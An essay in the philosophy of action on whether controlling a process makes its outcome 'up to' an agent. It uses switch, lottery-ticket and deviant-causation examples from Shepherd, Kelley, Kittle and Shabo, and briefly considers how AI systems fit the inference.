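# Whether controlling a process makes its outcome up to the agent, for people and for AI systems

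## What it means for an outcome to be up to someone

In the philosophy of action, an outcome is up to an agent when the agent has the power to settle whether it happens. A householder, for example, has this power over whether the heating is on but not over whether it snows. *Robustness and Up-to-us-ness* (Kittle 2017) traces the phrase's connection with moral responsibility back to Aristotle. Today the phrase appears mostly in debates about free will, because many people find it intuitive that an action is free only if it was up to the agent whether to perform it. In 2014 the philosopher Seth Shabo remarked that the phrase had largely escaped close examination. Philosophers who have examined it since then disagree about what kind of power an agent needs for an outcome to be up to them.

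People settle most things indirectly. They start or steer some process, and the process delivers the result. The step from the steering to the result has three lines:

1. S controls process P.
2. P yields outcome O.
3. So O is up to S.

A cook at a gas stove controls the flame that heats her soup, and so it is up to her whether the soup boils. She can turn the knob one way to make it boil or the other way to keep it from boiling, and she knows which way is which. Cases like this make it tempting to infer that whenever an agent controls a process, its outcome is up to the agent.

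The inference also looks hard to do without. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that people never do more than move their bodies and that the rest "is up to nature". If so, people boil soup and post letters by starting processes that produce those results. If the inference never held, hardly anything outside a person's own body would be up to anyone. But the cook knows what the flame will do, has a reliable stove, and could have left the soup cold, and lines 1 and 2 don't guarantee any of these advantages.

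### Control, cause, intention and responsibility

Something can cause an outcome without controlling it, as hogweed does when it causes burns and scars. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) argues that an agent exercises control when a plan guides her behaviour, her behaviour closely matches the plan as a result, and the match is not a fluke. She possesses control when she could produce such a match repeatedly, even if the circumstances changed somewhat. Shepherd's example of someone who lacks control is Frankie, a poor baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and sends the ball just over the fence. Frankie caused the home run and meant to. But he would probably have missed if the pitch had been an inch higher or a mile an hour faster, so the home run was not an exercise of control.

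Control in this sense comes in degrees. The best free-throw shooters in basketball have a great deal of it, even though they miss between 5 and 10 percent of their shots in games. Things that aren't agents can also have control. Engineers and biologists speak of control wherever they can model a system as driving itself towards a goal state, and Shepherd accepts that usage. In this sense a thermostat controls a heater, although few people would say that the temperature of the room is up to the thermostat. So Line 1 can be true of something even if nothing is up to it.

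Doing something intentionally is different again. Davidson imagined a man who shoots at someone and misses, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the intended victim to death. The man caused the death he intended, yet it sounds wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives one promising remedy, which is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. This excludes the man's case because he did not plan the stampede.

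An outcome can also be up to an agent who foresees it without aiming at it. Gilbert Harman described a sniper who fires at a soldier knowing that the shot will alert the enemy. Philosophers disagree about whether the sniper alerts the enemy intentionally, and Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argue that he does so neither intentionally nor unintentionally. Whichever view is right, alerting the enemy seems plainly up to the sniper, because he knew what firing would do and could have held his fire.

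It is harder to say whether having control over an outcome makes it up to the agent. Suppose a robber shows a gun and a passer-by hands over her money, intentionally and with excellent control. On Shepherd's account, handing it over was not up to her, because he explains "up to" as a sufficiently high degree of voluntary control, and compulsion makes control involuntary. Someone who thinks it is enough that she could either hand over the money or refuse will conclude that it was up to her.

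This stems from a disagreement about whether the agent needs alternatives. Shepherd distinguishes a simple reading of "up to", which requires only the high degree of voluntary control, from a robust reading, which also requires the same control over a second option. He thinks the simple reading is sometimes correct. A person's motivation may be so strong, and so central to how she sees the world, that she can do only one thing, and to him it does not sound wrong to say that this is up to her.

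Kittle takes "up to" to involve a two-way power, which differs depending on whether the phrase is about a state of affairs or an action. For it to be up to someone whether a stone is on the grass, she must be able to make it the case that the stone is there and able to make it the case that it is not. For it to be up to her whether she turns on a light, she must be able to turn it on and able to refrain. Refraining requires more than not acting, since a man who dies before thinking about the light does not turn it on, but does not refrain from turning it on either. So when the outcome in line 3 is a state of affairs, like the soup's boiling, Kittle's analysis requires that S be able both to produce it and to prevent it.

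Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. It often accompanies the power to settle an outcome, but either can exist without the other. It is up to a toddler whether his tower of bricks stays standing, but nobody holds him morally responsible when he knocks it down. Kittle describes a drunk driver who hits someone after drink has destroyed most of his control. Avoiding the collision is no longer up to him, yet he is responsible for it because he could have stayed sober or given his keys to a friend. Philosophers call this derivative responsibility. One might reply that the collision was up to him earlier in the evening, in which case the example shows responsibility without that power only at the moment of impact. Even so, a person is not excused just because the outcome was not up to him when it happened.

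Many philosophers think moral responsibility has two requirements. The control condition concerns what the agent could do, and the epistemic condition concerns what the agent knew or believed.

Carl Ginet's example of a hotel guest named Simon is a standard reason for separating control from knowledge. Simon flips what he takes to be an ordinary light switch and sets off a loud fire alarm. On the view that separates the two, Simon controls the flipping, and the flipping sets off the alarm, so he controls setting off the alarm, but his ignorance excuses him. This is nearly the same as inferring that an outcome is up to someone because they control the process that produces it, except that the conclusion here is that Simon controls the outcome. Philosophers who count knowledge as part of control reject that conclusion.

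### How many things did the man at the switch do?

Simon's mishap resembles an example from Davidson (1963). Pfeifer (1989) quotes it at the start of *Actions and Other Events*, a book-length study of the problem. A man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson comments, "I do not do four things, but only one", and that one thing has four descriptions.

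The idea of an action under a description comes from cases like this. The man's action was intentional under the description "flipping the switch" and unintentional under the description "alerting a prowler". For Davidson, alerting the prowler is still something the man did, because an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. An action can also be described by its consequences, even remote ones, an effect that Joel Feinberg compared to the stretching of an accordion. But the fact that the man alerted the prowler leaves open whether doing so was up to him.

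Before Davidson, Elizabeth Anscombe had asked whether a person who does several things by making one movement performs one action or several. In her example, a man moves his arm, and by doing so operates a pump, replenishes a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. She answered that he performs one action, since in the circumstances moving his arm up and down is operating the pump, and is also poisoning the household.

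Alvin Goldman counted several actions. For him, an action is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, and flipping a switch is a different property from turning on a light. Part of his case rests on the word "by". We can say that the man turned on the light by flipping the switch. We can't reverse this and say that he flipped the switch by turning on the light, and nobody turns on a light by turning on that same light. If the flipping and the turning on were the same action, it is hard to see how "by" could link them in only one direction.

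Another objection to treating pulling the trigger and killing the victim as one action is that they seem to have different effects. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds false to say that killing the victim caused the gun to fire. By Davidson's own test, events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and effects. Pfeifer defends the one-action view against both objections. Goldman, in *Action and Crime*, later argued for counting such actions separately, against Michael Moore, who identifies every complex act with a bodily movement.

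Irving Thalberg and others took a view between these positions, arguing that one action can have other actions as parts. On this view, the man's action of lighting the room includes his action of flipping the switch.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, most philosophers of action now agree that how many actions a person has performed has little or no bearing on other questions. Monroe Beardsley thought it might matter to the law. He cited a New Jersey woman who shot her boyfriend and received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how she could have committed two crimes in possessing the gun if she did not perform two actions.

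How we count actions mainly affects how we word claims about what is up to someone. On Davidson's count, the man performed one action, which may have been up to him under one description and not under another. On Goldman's count, he performed several, and some of them may have been up to him while others were not. Kittle adopts Davidson's count for convenience, because only then do "flipping the switch" and "alerting a prowler" refer to the same action, which matters for a point of logic about swapping one description for another.

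### Intensional contexts

A true sentence usually stays true when you replace one name for a thing with another. For example, Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* entry uses this argument to illustrate the rule, then examines cases where it seems to fail.

Shabo gives an example of one such place. Peter believes that the masked man robbed the poor box, and the masked man is in fact Rob. It does not follow that Peter believes Rob to be the robber, since Peter may not know who was behind the mask. The frame "Peter believes that..." creates an intensional (not "intentional") context, where swapping two descriptions of the same thing can make a true sentence false. A frame in which such swaps never do this is extensional.

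Peter does not know that Rob is the masked man, which explains why he would not draw the conclusion himself. But his ignorance does not yet explain how a good rule of logic could lead to a falsehood, because the argument's only two premises are both true and neither is about that ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly and does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent.

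Some intensional contexts have nothing to do with anyone's mind. Suppose there are nine planets. Then the number of planets is three squared. But the fact that the number of planets is nine is contingent, meaning it might have been otherwise, while the fact that three squared is nine is not.

Whether a man did something "intentionally", like whether he "believes" something, depends on how it is described. Davidson counts a man's flipping a switch and his alerting a prowler as the same action, but the man flipped the switch intentionally and did not intentionally alert the prowler. Whether "up to" also depends on description makes a large difference to the inference from process to outcome. If it does, as Shabo claims, then line 3 may be true under one description of O and false under another, even though the process is the same.

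### Where an AI system enters the inference

An AI system can fill either of two roles in the three lines, and each raises a question that must be answered separately. If the system is S, the controller, as when a program steers a piece of machinery, the question is whether the outcome was up to the system. If it is P, the process, and a person controls it, the question is whether the outcome was up to that person.

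Both questions concern what the controller can bring about or prevent and, on some accounts, what information the controller has, not whether the system is conscious. Several philosophers deny that intentional action always needs conscious thought, even in human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste need not be aware of the relevant beliefs and desires at the time, provided that the cook would have reasoned from them if aware of them.

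Whether an AI system is an agent is a separate dispute. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and intentions to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, which leaves no obvious obstacle to counting artificial systems as agents. Realists about the mind also require internal states that represent the world in the right way, and they find it far from obvious that artificial systems have any. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a minimal kind of agency that requires a metabolism but no mental states, which includes bacteria and excludes artificial systems. This dispute affects whether anything could be up to an AI system, but it does not affect line 1, because control in the engineers' sense does not require an agent, and we can ask what was up to the person in charge of the system without settling the dispute.

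## Switching on a light, where the inference holds

Davidson's man comes home, flips the switch and lights the room. Leaving the prowler aside, he controls the switch and the switch turns on the light, so it is plainly up to him whether the room is lit. Yet both premises would still be true if a burglar had forced him to flip the switch at gunpoint, or if the switch worked only one evening in fifty and happened to work on this one. The conclusion must therefore depend on something more than the premises, and Shepherd's account of control is detailed enough to show what that might be.

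### Plans and success rates

The account starts with a plan, a mental state that represents a goal and a way of reaching it. Following the philosopher Myles Brand, Shepherd models a plan as a set of kinds of behaviour, an ordering that shows which depends on which, and a goal. The householder's plan is to reach for the switch and then press it, and its goal is a lit room. An electrician might make the same movements to test the wiring. His plan would have a different goal, which he could achieve even if the light stayed off.

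An agent succeeds when what happens matches the plan. A single success may be luck, so Shepherd measures control across a set of circumstances in which the agent has the plan and acts on it. The agent's degree of control is the share of those circumstances in which he succeeds. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws at the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, gets within an inch of it 46 times and gets within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for getting within five inches of it.

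A well-selected set should be large enough that adding more cases hardly changes the share, and whoever draws it up should specify which features stay fixed and which vary. For the householder, one might fix the wiring and vary how tired he is and what he is carrying. Different sets can give different results, and Shepherd imagines an agent who scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.26 for the same goal across three of them. He declines to average the scores because an average would hide why the agent does well in some conditions and badly in others.

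Suppose there is a power cut tonight. Across all the evenings of the year, the householder's plan nearly always works, but across evenings without electricity it never does, and tonight belongs to both sets. It would be odd to say that lighting the room is up to him tonight, so anyone applying the account has to hold the power supply fixed as it actually is. Shepherd does something similar when he explains what it is to exercise control on a particular occasion, but his definition of "up to" requires only a well-selected set that includes the occasion.

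Voluntary control also requires that nothing prevent the agent from forming the plan. A man with a phobia of switches might light the room every time he tried, but if he cannot bring himself to try, he lacks voluntary control over the light. Nor may anything compel the agent to form the plan or carry it out, so the burglar's victim lacks voluntary control too. Shepherd relies on a rough, everyday notion of compulsion and admits that this leaves his account incomplete.

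These requirements spell out Shepherd's simple reading of "up to". On this reading, the agent only needs to have a sufficiently high degree of voluntary control, so lighting the room can be up to a man who sits in the dark all evening beside a working switch. Lighting the room is also up to the householder on the robust reading, because he has a second option, leaving the room dark, that he controls just as well.

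The two readings give different answers if a timer will turn on the light at six o'clock and the householder cannot override it. He can turn on the light himself just before six, but he cannot keep the room dark. On the simple reading, it is up to him that the room is lit at six, because he has a plan that reliably achieves this. On the robust reading it isn't, and Kittle's requirement that an agent be able both to produce and to prevent the outcome gives the same answer. Shepherd thinks the simple reading could be worded with "whether" without distorting it. Yet it sounds wrong to say that it is up to the householder whether the room is lit at six, which is a reason to prefer the robust reading for outcomes of this kind.

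### How often must the switch work?

An invented example shows why the words "sufficiently high" matter. Suppose the householder flips the switch once an evening for 100 evenings in each of two houses. The light comes on 98 times in the first house and 30 times in the second, where the switch is worn. He has the same control over his hand in both houses, but his control over the light is 0.98 in the first and 0.30 in the second. In either house, he can always keep the room dark by leaving the switch alone. So in the second house, keeping the room dark is up to him, but lighting it may not be.

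Shepherd sets no threshold, and his sporting examples suggest that no single threshold would suit every case. He finds it plausible that the best free-throw shooters have voluntary control over their shots. For three-point shots, taken from much further away, he calls 40 percent in games a great number. A threshold of 0.9 would suit free throws, but it would mean that scoring from further away was never up to even an excellent shooter. The worn switch would meet a threshold of 0.25, yet it is hard to say that lighting the room is up to someone when the light fails to come on seven times in ten.

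The householder has more control with the worn switch if he has time to try again. Suppose each try has a 0.3 chance of working, regardless of earlier tries. The chance that *k* tries all fail is 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 0.66 for three tries and 0.98 for eleven. If he has a minute to spare and plans to keep flipping until the light comes on, he has as much control over the light as he would with one flip of the good switch. If he needs the light at once, his chance is only 0.3. Whether lighting the room is up to him therefore depends on which plans he has time for, as well as on the switch.

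### Direct control and complete control

The householder controls the light through a finger, a switch and a length of wire, and even the good switch fails twice in 100 evenings. Anyone who suspects for these reasons that only the movement of his finger is really up to him is confusing two ideas that Mele (2016) distinguishes in *Direct control*.

Mele does not fully define direct control, but he proposes as a condition that a person who controls something directly does not control it only by controlling something else. If Joe drags a log to a woodpile with a rope, he controls the log only by controlling the rope, so his control over the log is indirect. The householder's control over the light is also indirect, because he controls it only by controlling the switch. Control is complete when it leaves no chance of failure.

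Mele's example of direct control without complete control is Sol, a subject in a neuroscience experiment. Whenever Sol hears a tone, he decides whether to press the Q key with his left index finger or the P key with his right, and then presses it. He does this more than forty times in an hour. A randomising device in the keyboard creates a small chance that the key will stick before it goes all the way down, so Sol never has complete control over whether he fully presses the key he has chosen. But when the key goes all the way down, he may have exercised direct control over pressing it. Some philosophers would say that he directly controls only his finger movement, because they count only that as something he does without doing anything else first.

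In a second version, Mele puts the device in Sol's brain, so that his intention to press a key occasionally produces no movement. Sol then lacks complete control over his finger as well as the light, though he may still control the finger directly whenever it moves. Shepherd observes that people sometimes fail even at walking or pronouncing a familiar word. If an outcome were up to someone only when they had complete control over it, almost nothing would be up to anyone.

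Indirectness matters mainly because a longer process has more steps that can fail. Suppose a process has ten independent steps and each works 98 times in 100. The whole process then works only about 82 times in 100. But Shepherd sees no guarantee that people have more control over what they control directly than over what they control indirectly. Someone with a tremor may have poor control over the path of his finger but excellent control over the light, because a wall switch needs only a rough push.

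Lighting a room by flipping a switch is also a stock example of a nonbasic action, an action someone performs by taking a means. Kelley (2022) writes in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action* that nearly all philosophers think the means constitutes the action, so that flipping the switch constitutes lighting the room. She argues that a means can instead cause the action. On both views, the householder lights the room by flipping the switch, and a faulty switch reduces his control over the light.

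### When the intended outcome arrives by the wrong route

A person can have a plan, want the outcome and get it without controlling how it came about. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. This happened because he wanted it, but he did not let go intentionally. As Bill Brewer explains, the climber's belief and desire give him a reason to let go, but he does not let go for that reason.

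Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In Davidson's story of the stampeding pigs, the deviation comes after the man fires, whereas here it comes between the climber's state of mind and the movement of his hand. Similarly, suppose the householder means to turn on the light, but the thought of what he may find in the room startles him and his elbow jerks against the switch. It may well have been up to him whether the room was lit, since he could have pressed the switch or stayed away from it. But he did not exercise that power when his elbow hit the switch.

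Davidson required that a person's reasons cause the action "in the right way", but he thought it hopeless to try to spell out what that way is. Keil defends Davidson's pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, while Shepherd believes he can spell out the right way.

Shepherd starts from the agent's actual circumstances and asks how things might have varied from there. The description of those circumstances has to include everything relevant about the agent's state. In his example, Tormund is anxious but well rested. We would expect him to do badly if we considered only his anxiety, and well if we considered only his rest. We can't tell from either fact alone whether an actual success of his was deviant, so the set of circumstances has to include both.

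Given such a set, an agent's behaviour is non-deviantly caused when the plan is among its causes, the agent comes about as close to fulfilling the plan as is normal for him in those circumstances, and the causal route leads to that result often enough when taken in those circumstances. Pressing the switch with a finger passes this test. The startled elbow fails it, because most such jerks would miss the switch. The climber also fails it, provided that most attacks of nerves would leave the rope in his hand.

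In *The Contours of Control*, which gives an earlier version of the account, Shepherd separates exercising control from getting the result. In one example, Becky wants to put a basketball through the hoop without touching the rim. One of her shots hits the back of the rim, bounces up, grazes the top of the backboard and drops in. Another is closer to what she planned, but it catches the rim and rolls out. Shepherd denies that she exercised more control over the shot that scored, because the score depended on an odd bounce.

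The test gives a less comfortable result when almost any route leads to success. Suppose the climber's grip is so weak that a deep breath would be enough to drop his partner. Shepherd first asks what the climber planned. If he planned to open his hand in a certain way, a nervous tremor may not match the plan. Shepherd then considers a harder case, in which an angel is balanced on the head of a pin and any movement will topple it. The devil has afflicted the angel so that its intentions produce random movements. The angel intends to fall, with no more detailed plan than that, and it succeeds every time. Shepherd writes, "If there are a million ways to get it, choose one," and accepts that each fall is non-deviantly caused, whichever movement brings it about.

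This is consistent, but it shows how little a reliable route may involve. The angel can't control which way it moves, and it couldn't carry out a plan to stay on the pin, because intending to stay would also set off a random movement. So falling may be up to the angel on the simple reading, but it isn't on the robust one. The householder, by contrast, controls where his finger goes and can also keep it in his pocket.

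Success can also be rare without being deviant. Shepherd considers an agent who succeeds 4 percent of the time. If the successes and failures come about in the same way, he counts none of them as deviant and attributes the successes partly to luck. Similarly, when the worn switch lights the room, it does so in the ordinary way, but the householder doesn't succeed often enough.

### Objections to the appeal to reliability

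Erasmus Mayr has criticised theories that make control depend on a link between what a person intends and how their body moves. In one of his examples, taken from Scott Sehon, a baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and succeeds. If he had aimed at 69 or 71, his arm might have moved at the same speed. The movement is still intentional, so control cannot require every small change in the intention to produce a matching change in the movement. Shepherd agrees, and requires only that the behaviour fall within a suitable range.

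Mayr thinks this retreat fails for abilities that are simply on or off. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. Another can't wiggle his, but he intends to, and this time the intention makes them move by some deviant route. Neither man's ears would have moved without his intention, so we can't use that fact to tell which man acted. Shepherd answers by looking at more attempts, since the first man can do it again and the second presumably can't. This answer also suits a light switch. Because the switch has only two positions, the householder can't light the room slightly differently, but he can show his control by lighting it again.

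Sehon's own objection concerns the word "reliable". Causal theories of action are meant to explain purposeful behaviour by its causes, without assuming purposes from the start. Jesús Aguilar, whose theory resembles Shepherd's, requires a reliable mechanism between mental state and behaviour. Sehon suspects that this requirement assumes purposes after all. On his interpretation, calling an agent reliable is a claim about what the agent would do in other circumstances, even with different mental states, and such a claim is really about sensitivity to reasons. Shepherd replies that his own test keeps the agent's plan the same in every case. This answers the objection as Sehon put it, since the agent's aims no longer vary.

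It answers the philosopher Kim Frost less well. Frost's comments appear in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency*, by Frost, Paul and Shepherd (2021). Frost suspects that people who choose the set of circumstances already rely on a judgement about which cases are deviant. If they do, the success rates cannot explain what deviance is.

Frost also finds the account too strict. Shepherd tells of an opponent who won a school basketball game by leaping with his back to the basket and flipping the ball up. It spun around the rim and fell in. Shepherd denies that the opponent scored intentionally. Frost thinks he did, because he knew where the basket was and threw the ball there to score, even though he would have missed on most other attempts.

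Neither of Frost's objections casts doubt on the inference in the case of an ordinary light switch. We can count how often the light comes on without deciding what makes an action intentional, and the person flipping the switch doesn't rely on luck. The objections are stronger when success is rare or when people disagree about which attempts to count.

### Kelley's three conditions

In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley gives a different set of three conditions for control. She defines an action, in the sense that interests her, as a movement that the mover controls. She also explains what it means to control the movement of something else, such as a steering wheel. She holds that whether someone controls a movement depends on how it is described, as does whether someone does a thing intentionally.

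The aim condition requires the controller to represent the movement as something to bring about. A driver who accidentally knocks the steering wheel while waving to a friend moves the wheel without controlling it. The aim need not be conscious, but it must belong to the person and not merely to some subsystem within them.

The modal condition concerns what would have happened if things had been slightly different, and it rules out flukes. Kelley describes two basketball players to show two ways of meeting it. One can make a free throw when she is tired or cold, indoors or out. The other can make many different kinds of free throw, off the backboard or off the front of the rim, but only in very precise circumstances. Both have a good deal of control. Shepherd's success rates measure the first player's kind of control, because they keep the plan the same and vary the circumstances. His robust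 reading adds something closer to the second player's kind. The householder has both kinds, since he could light the room with his arms full of shopping, and the room would have stayed dark if he had aimed to leave it that way.

The explanatory condition requires that the aim help to explain the success. The rest of the explanation must lie either mostly within the controller's body and mind or in something external that the controller uses as a means. Kelley imagines a patient who intends to kick his leg. A mind-reading doctor detects the intention and taps the patient's knee to fulfil it. The doctor is so skilled that the kick would have happened despite all sorts of obstacles. The patient aimed at the kick, and his aim helps to explain it, but the doctor controls it. If the patient had known about the doctor and planned to kick by means of the tap, both would have controlled the kick.

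Suppose, similarly, that the switch by the householder's door is disconnected, and that a housemate who sees him reach for it always turns on the light from another room. The householder's plan to light the room helps to cause the light to come on, and it comes on every time. On Shepherd's measure, he has as much control over the light as someone with a working switch, but on Kelley's conditions he has none until he finds out about the housemate and starts to rely on him. With a working switch, the wires and the power station also lie outside him, but he uses them as means. It doesn't matter that other people keep the power station running. As Kelley remarks, postal workers share control over the mailing of a letter, and mailing it is still the sender's action.

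Kelley disagrees with Shepherd about the climber. She thinks he has slight control over dropping his partner, because he intended to do it, he would also have done it in a range of similar situations in which he intended it, and his own shaking hands explain the fall. But she thinks he lacks the kind of control that intentional action requires, and he may not have enough for the fall to count as his action at all. For readers who find this too generous, she offers a stricter version, in which the right sort of facts about the climber's body and mind must explain the fall. But "the right sort" still needs explaining, much as Davidson's "in the right way" did.

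Like Shepherd, Kelley does not specify how much control is enough. She holds that when people speak of control as something a person either has or lacks, they tacitly refer to some level that counts as enough. If that level is low, even an unskilled player's bullseye can count as an action. By the same reasoning, the worn switch might give the householder enough control for some purposes but not for others.

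### What is true of the householder

When the householder lights the room with a working switch, his case meets these conditions:

- He has a plan to light the room, and flipping the switch is his means of doing it.
- Nothing prevents him from forming the plan, and nothing compels him to form it or carry it out.
- In circumstances like his, the plan succeeds often enough. Neither Shepherd nor Kelley says how often that is, but 98 times in 100 is plainly enough for a light.
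- The light comes on because he set out to turn it on, and by a route that reliably leads from his plan to a lit room.
- He knowingly uses whatever lies between his finger and the light as a means, as Kelley requires.
- He could have left the room dark, and he had just as much control over doing that. The simple reading does not require this, but the robust reading and Kittle's analysis do.

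## Picking the winning ticket without knowing which one it is

The householder knows what his switch does. Another agent might have equally reliable control and equally good alternatives but not know which option leads to the outcome he wants. In 2014 Shabo described such an agent, Tom, who is picking a lottery ticket. It is up to Tom whether he picks the left ticket, and the left ticket is the winner. In Shabo's view, it doesn't follow that it is up to Tom whether he picks the winner.

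To keep chance out of the example, suppose there are only two tickets and an official drew the winner yesterday, so nothing anyone does now will change which ticket wins. The result is in a sealed envelope. Tom must take one ticket and can easily reach either. If he reaches left, he will pick the winner, and if he reaches right, he will pick the loser. So he controls a process that reliably yields the outcome, could prevent the outcome as easily as produce it, and lacks only the information in the envelope.

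### The two readings

Shabo's example challenges this argument:

1. It is up to Tom whether he picks the left ticket.
2. The left ticket is the winning ticket.
3. So it is up to Tom whether he picks the winning ticket.

The conclusion is ambiguous. In the two versions below, the brackets mark the scope of "it is up to Tom whether", meaning the part of the sentence that the phrase governs:

- **Intensional reading:** It is up to Tom whether [he picks the winning ticket].
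- **Extensional reading:** The winning ticket is such that it is up to Tom whether [he picks it].

On the intensional reading, the claim is about picking the winning ticket under that description. On the extensional reading, "the winning ticket" only identifies which ticket is meant, and the claim is about taking that ticket, however we describe it.

The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let U stand for "it is up to Tom whether", W(*x*) for "*x* is the one winning ticket" and P(*x*) for "Tom picks *x*". The symbol ∃*x* means "there is an *x* such that", and ∧ means "and".

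- Intensional: U(∃*x* (W(*x*) ∧ P(*x*)))
- Extensional: ∃*x* (W(*x*) ∧ U(P(*x*)))

The argument is valid on the extensional reading. Call the left ticket L. The first premise, read as a claim about that ticket, is U(P(L)), and the second is W(L). So there is a winning ticket, L, and it is up to Tom whether he picks it. In the same way, if the left ticket is crumpled and it is the winning ticket, then the winning ticket is crumpled.

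On the intensional reading, we could reach the conclusion only by replacing "the left ticket" with "the winning ticket" inside the scope of U. If Shabo is right, both premises are true of Tom and the conclusion is false, so this replacement is not safe and the argument is invalid.

People can therefore disagree about Tom while agreeing on all the facts. Suppose he takes the ticket on the right and loses. A friend who opens the envelope might tell him, "It was up to you. You only had to reach left." On the extensional reading, the friend is correct. But if the friend had told him beforehand that it was up to him whether he picked the winner, Tom could fairly have objected that it wasn't, because he didn't know which ticket to take.

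Philosophers who separate control from knowledge, as in Ginet's example of the hotel guest and the fire alarm, can resist Shabo here by holding that Tom has the power to pick the winner and merely doesn't know how to use it. The conclusion is then true on both readings. But suppose Tina faces the same two tickets after looking inside the envelope. She can win or lose as she chooses, while Tom can do either only by luck. If "up to" does not mark this difference, we need some other phrase that does, and that phrase would create an intensional context for the same reason.

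### Is the trouble that another ticket might have won?

The swap might fail for a reason other than Tom's ignorance. The draw could have gone the other way. Then "the winning ticket" would have referred to the ticket on the right, and picking the left one would not have been picking the winner. Swaps fail for this kind of reason in the example about the number of planets, and perhaps after "up to" as well.

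We can test this explanation by replacing "the winning ticket" in Shabo's example with "the ticket that actually wins", where "actually" ties the description to the real draw. The new description refers to the left-hand ticket even when we imagine a draw that the right-hand ticket wins. We also need to replace "the left ticket", because someone might have laid the tickets out the other way round, so we use L as a name for the ticket that is in fact on the left. "Tom picks L" and "Tom picks the ticket that actually wins" are then true in exactly the same possible situations, which makes them necessarily equivalent.

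Yet the swap still seems to fail. It is up to Tom whether he picks L, since he can see it and take it. But he learns nothing about the envelope from the word "actually", so he has no better idea how to pick the ticket that actually wins than how to pick the winner. The possibility that another ticket might have won cannot explain this, because the reworded description cannot refer to another ticket.

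If Tom then sees the result, it becomes up to him whether he picks the ticket that actually wins. The draw, the tickets and the meanings of the two sentences all stay the same. Since only his knowledge has changed, his earlier ignorance best explains why picking the winner was not up to him before. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks it was up to Tom all along, because that person sees nothing to explain.

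Some philosophers doubt that the English word "actually" works in this technical way. Using a name instead avoids the problem. Suppose the official decides to call whichever ticket won "Victor". "L" and "Victor" then name the same ticket, so L could not have been a different ticket from Victor. Tom can know how Victor got its name and still not know which ticket to take if he wants Victor.

### A definition of choice that leaves out knowledge

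Lampert and Merlussi (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Counteractuals, and Free Choice*, use "actually" in discussing Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, which does not concern ignorance. The argument concludes that our acts are not up to us if the distant past and the laws of nature determine them. It depends on a rule about when a lack of choice over one truth carries over to another. Alexander Pruss proved a version of that rule from a formal definition, on which nobody has a choice about a truth if nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the statement would be false.

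Suppose Tom happens to take L. On Pruss's definition, he has a choice about whether he picks the winner, because he could have taken the other ticket, and then "Tom picks the winner" would have been false. The definition requires only that he can perform the act, not that he knows what its result would be.

The definition also implies that if two statements are necessarily equivalent, Tom has a choice about both or about neither. On David Lewis's standard account of such conditionals, "if Tom had taken the other ticket, this statement would have been false" is true when the statement is false in the possible situations most like ours in which he takes the other ticket. Necessarily equivalent statements are false in the same situations, so any act that would have made one false would also have made the other false. Anyone who thinks that it is up to Tom whether he picks L, but not whether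 he picks the ticket that actually wins, needs to add something to the definition.

Lampert and Merlussi also find the definition inadequate, but for another reason. If Nina raises her hand, then in their technical sense it is necessarily true that she actually raises her hand, because "actually" always refers to what she really did. Nothing she could have done would have made this false, so by the definition she had no choice about it. But they think it was up to her, since it is true only because she decided to raise her hand. They make the same point with a fictional history of the Beatles in which John Lennon volunteers to be the lead singer. It is then necessarily true that the actual lead singer is John Lennon, but this was still up to him.

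They conclude that people can have a choice about one statement but not about another that is necessarily equivalent to it. Philosophers call a sentence frame hyperintensional if it distinguishes between such statements. Neither Nina nor John is missing any information, so ignorance cannot be the only thing that makes "up to" hyperintensional. In their examples, the important question is what makes a statement true.

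Tom's knowledge makes the difference in his case, even if Nina's doesn't in hers. The two cases might seem alike, because whether Tom picks the winning ticket depends partly on the draw, which was never up to him. But he has no more control over the draw after he has read the result, when picking the winner does seem to be up to him.

Lampert and Merlussi propose a repair to the definition of having a choice. When we ask what would have happened in some other situation, they propose that we treat that situation as the actual one. If Nina had kept her hand down, and that had been the actual course of events, it would have been false that she actually raised it, so she had a choice after all. This suggests an objection to the ticket test. If we treat a different draw as the actual one, "the ticket that actually wins" refers to the right-hand ticket, so the word "actually" removes one kind of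 contingency and leaves another. But the remaining kind is still there after Tom has read the result, so it doesn't explain why he lacked the power before. The repair also doesn't take his ignorance into account. If he had taken the right-hand ticket, the draw would still have gone as it did and he would have picked the loser, so he has a choice under the repaired definition too.

### What Tom needs to know

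Suppose the rules allow Tom to take both tickets or neither. If he wants the winning ticket he can take both, and if he doesn't he can walk away. It is then up to him whether he gets it, even though he has no idea which one it is. He needs to know what to do to get the winning ticket, rather than which ticket it is.

If he may take one ticket or none, but not both, he still knows how to avoid getting the winner, because he can leave both tickets on the table. But he doesn't know how to get the winner. Since a two-way power requires knowing how to bring about either outcome, it is not up to him whether he picks the winner.

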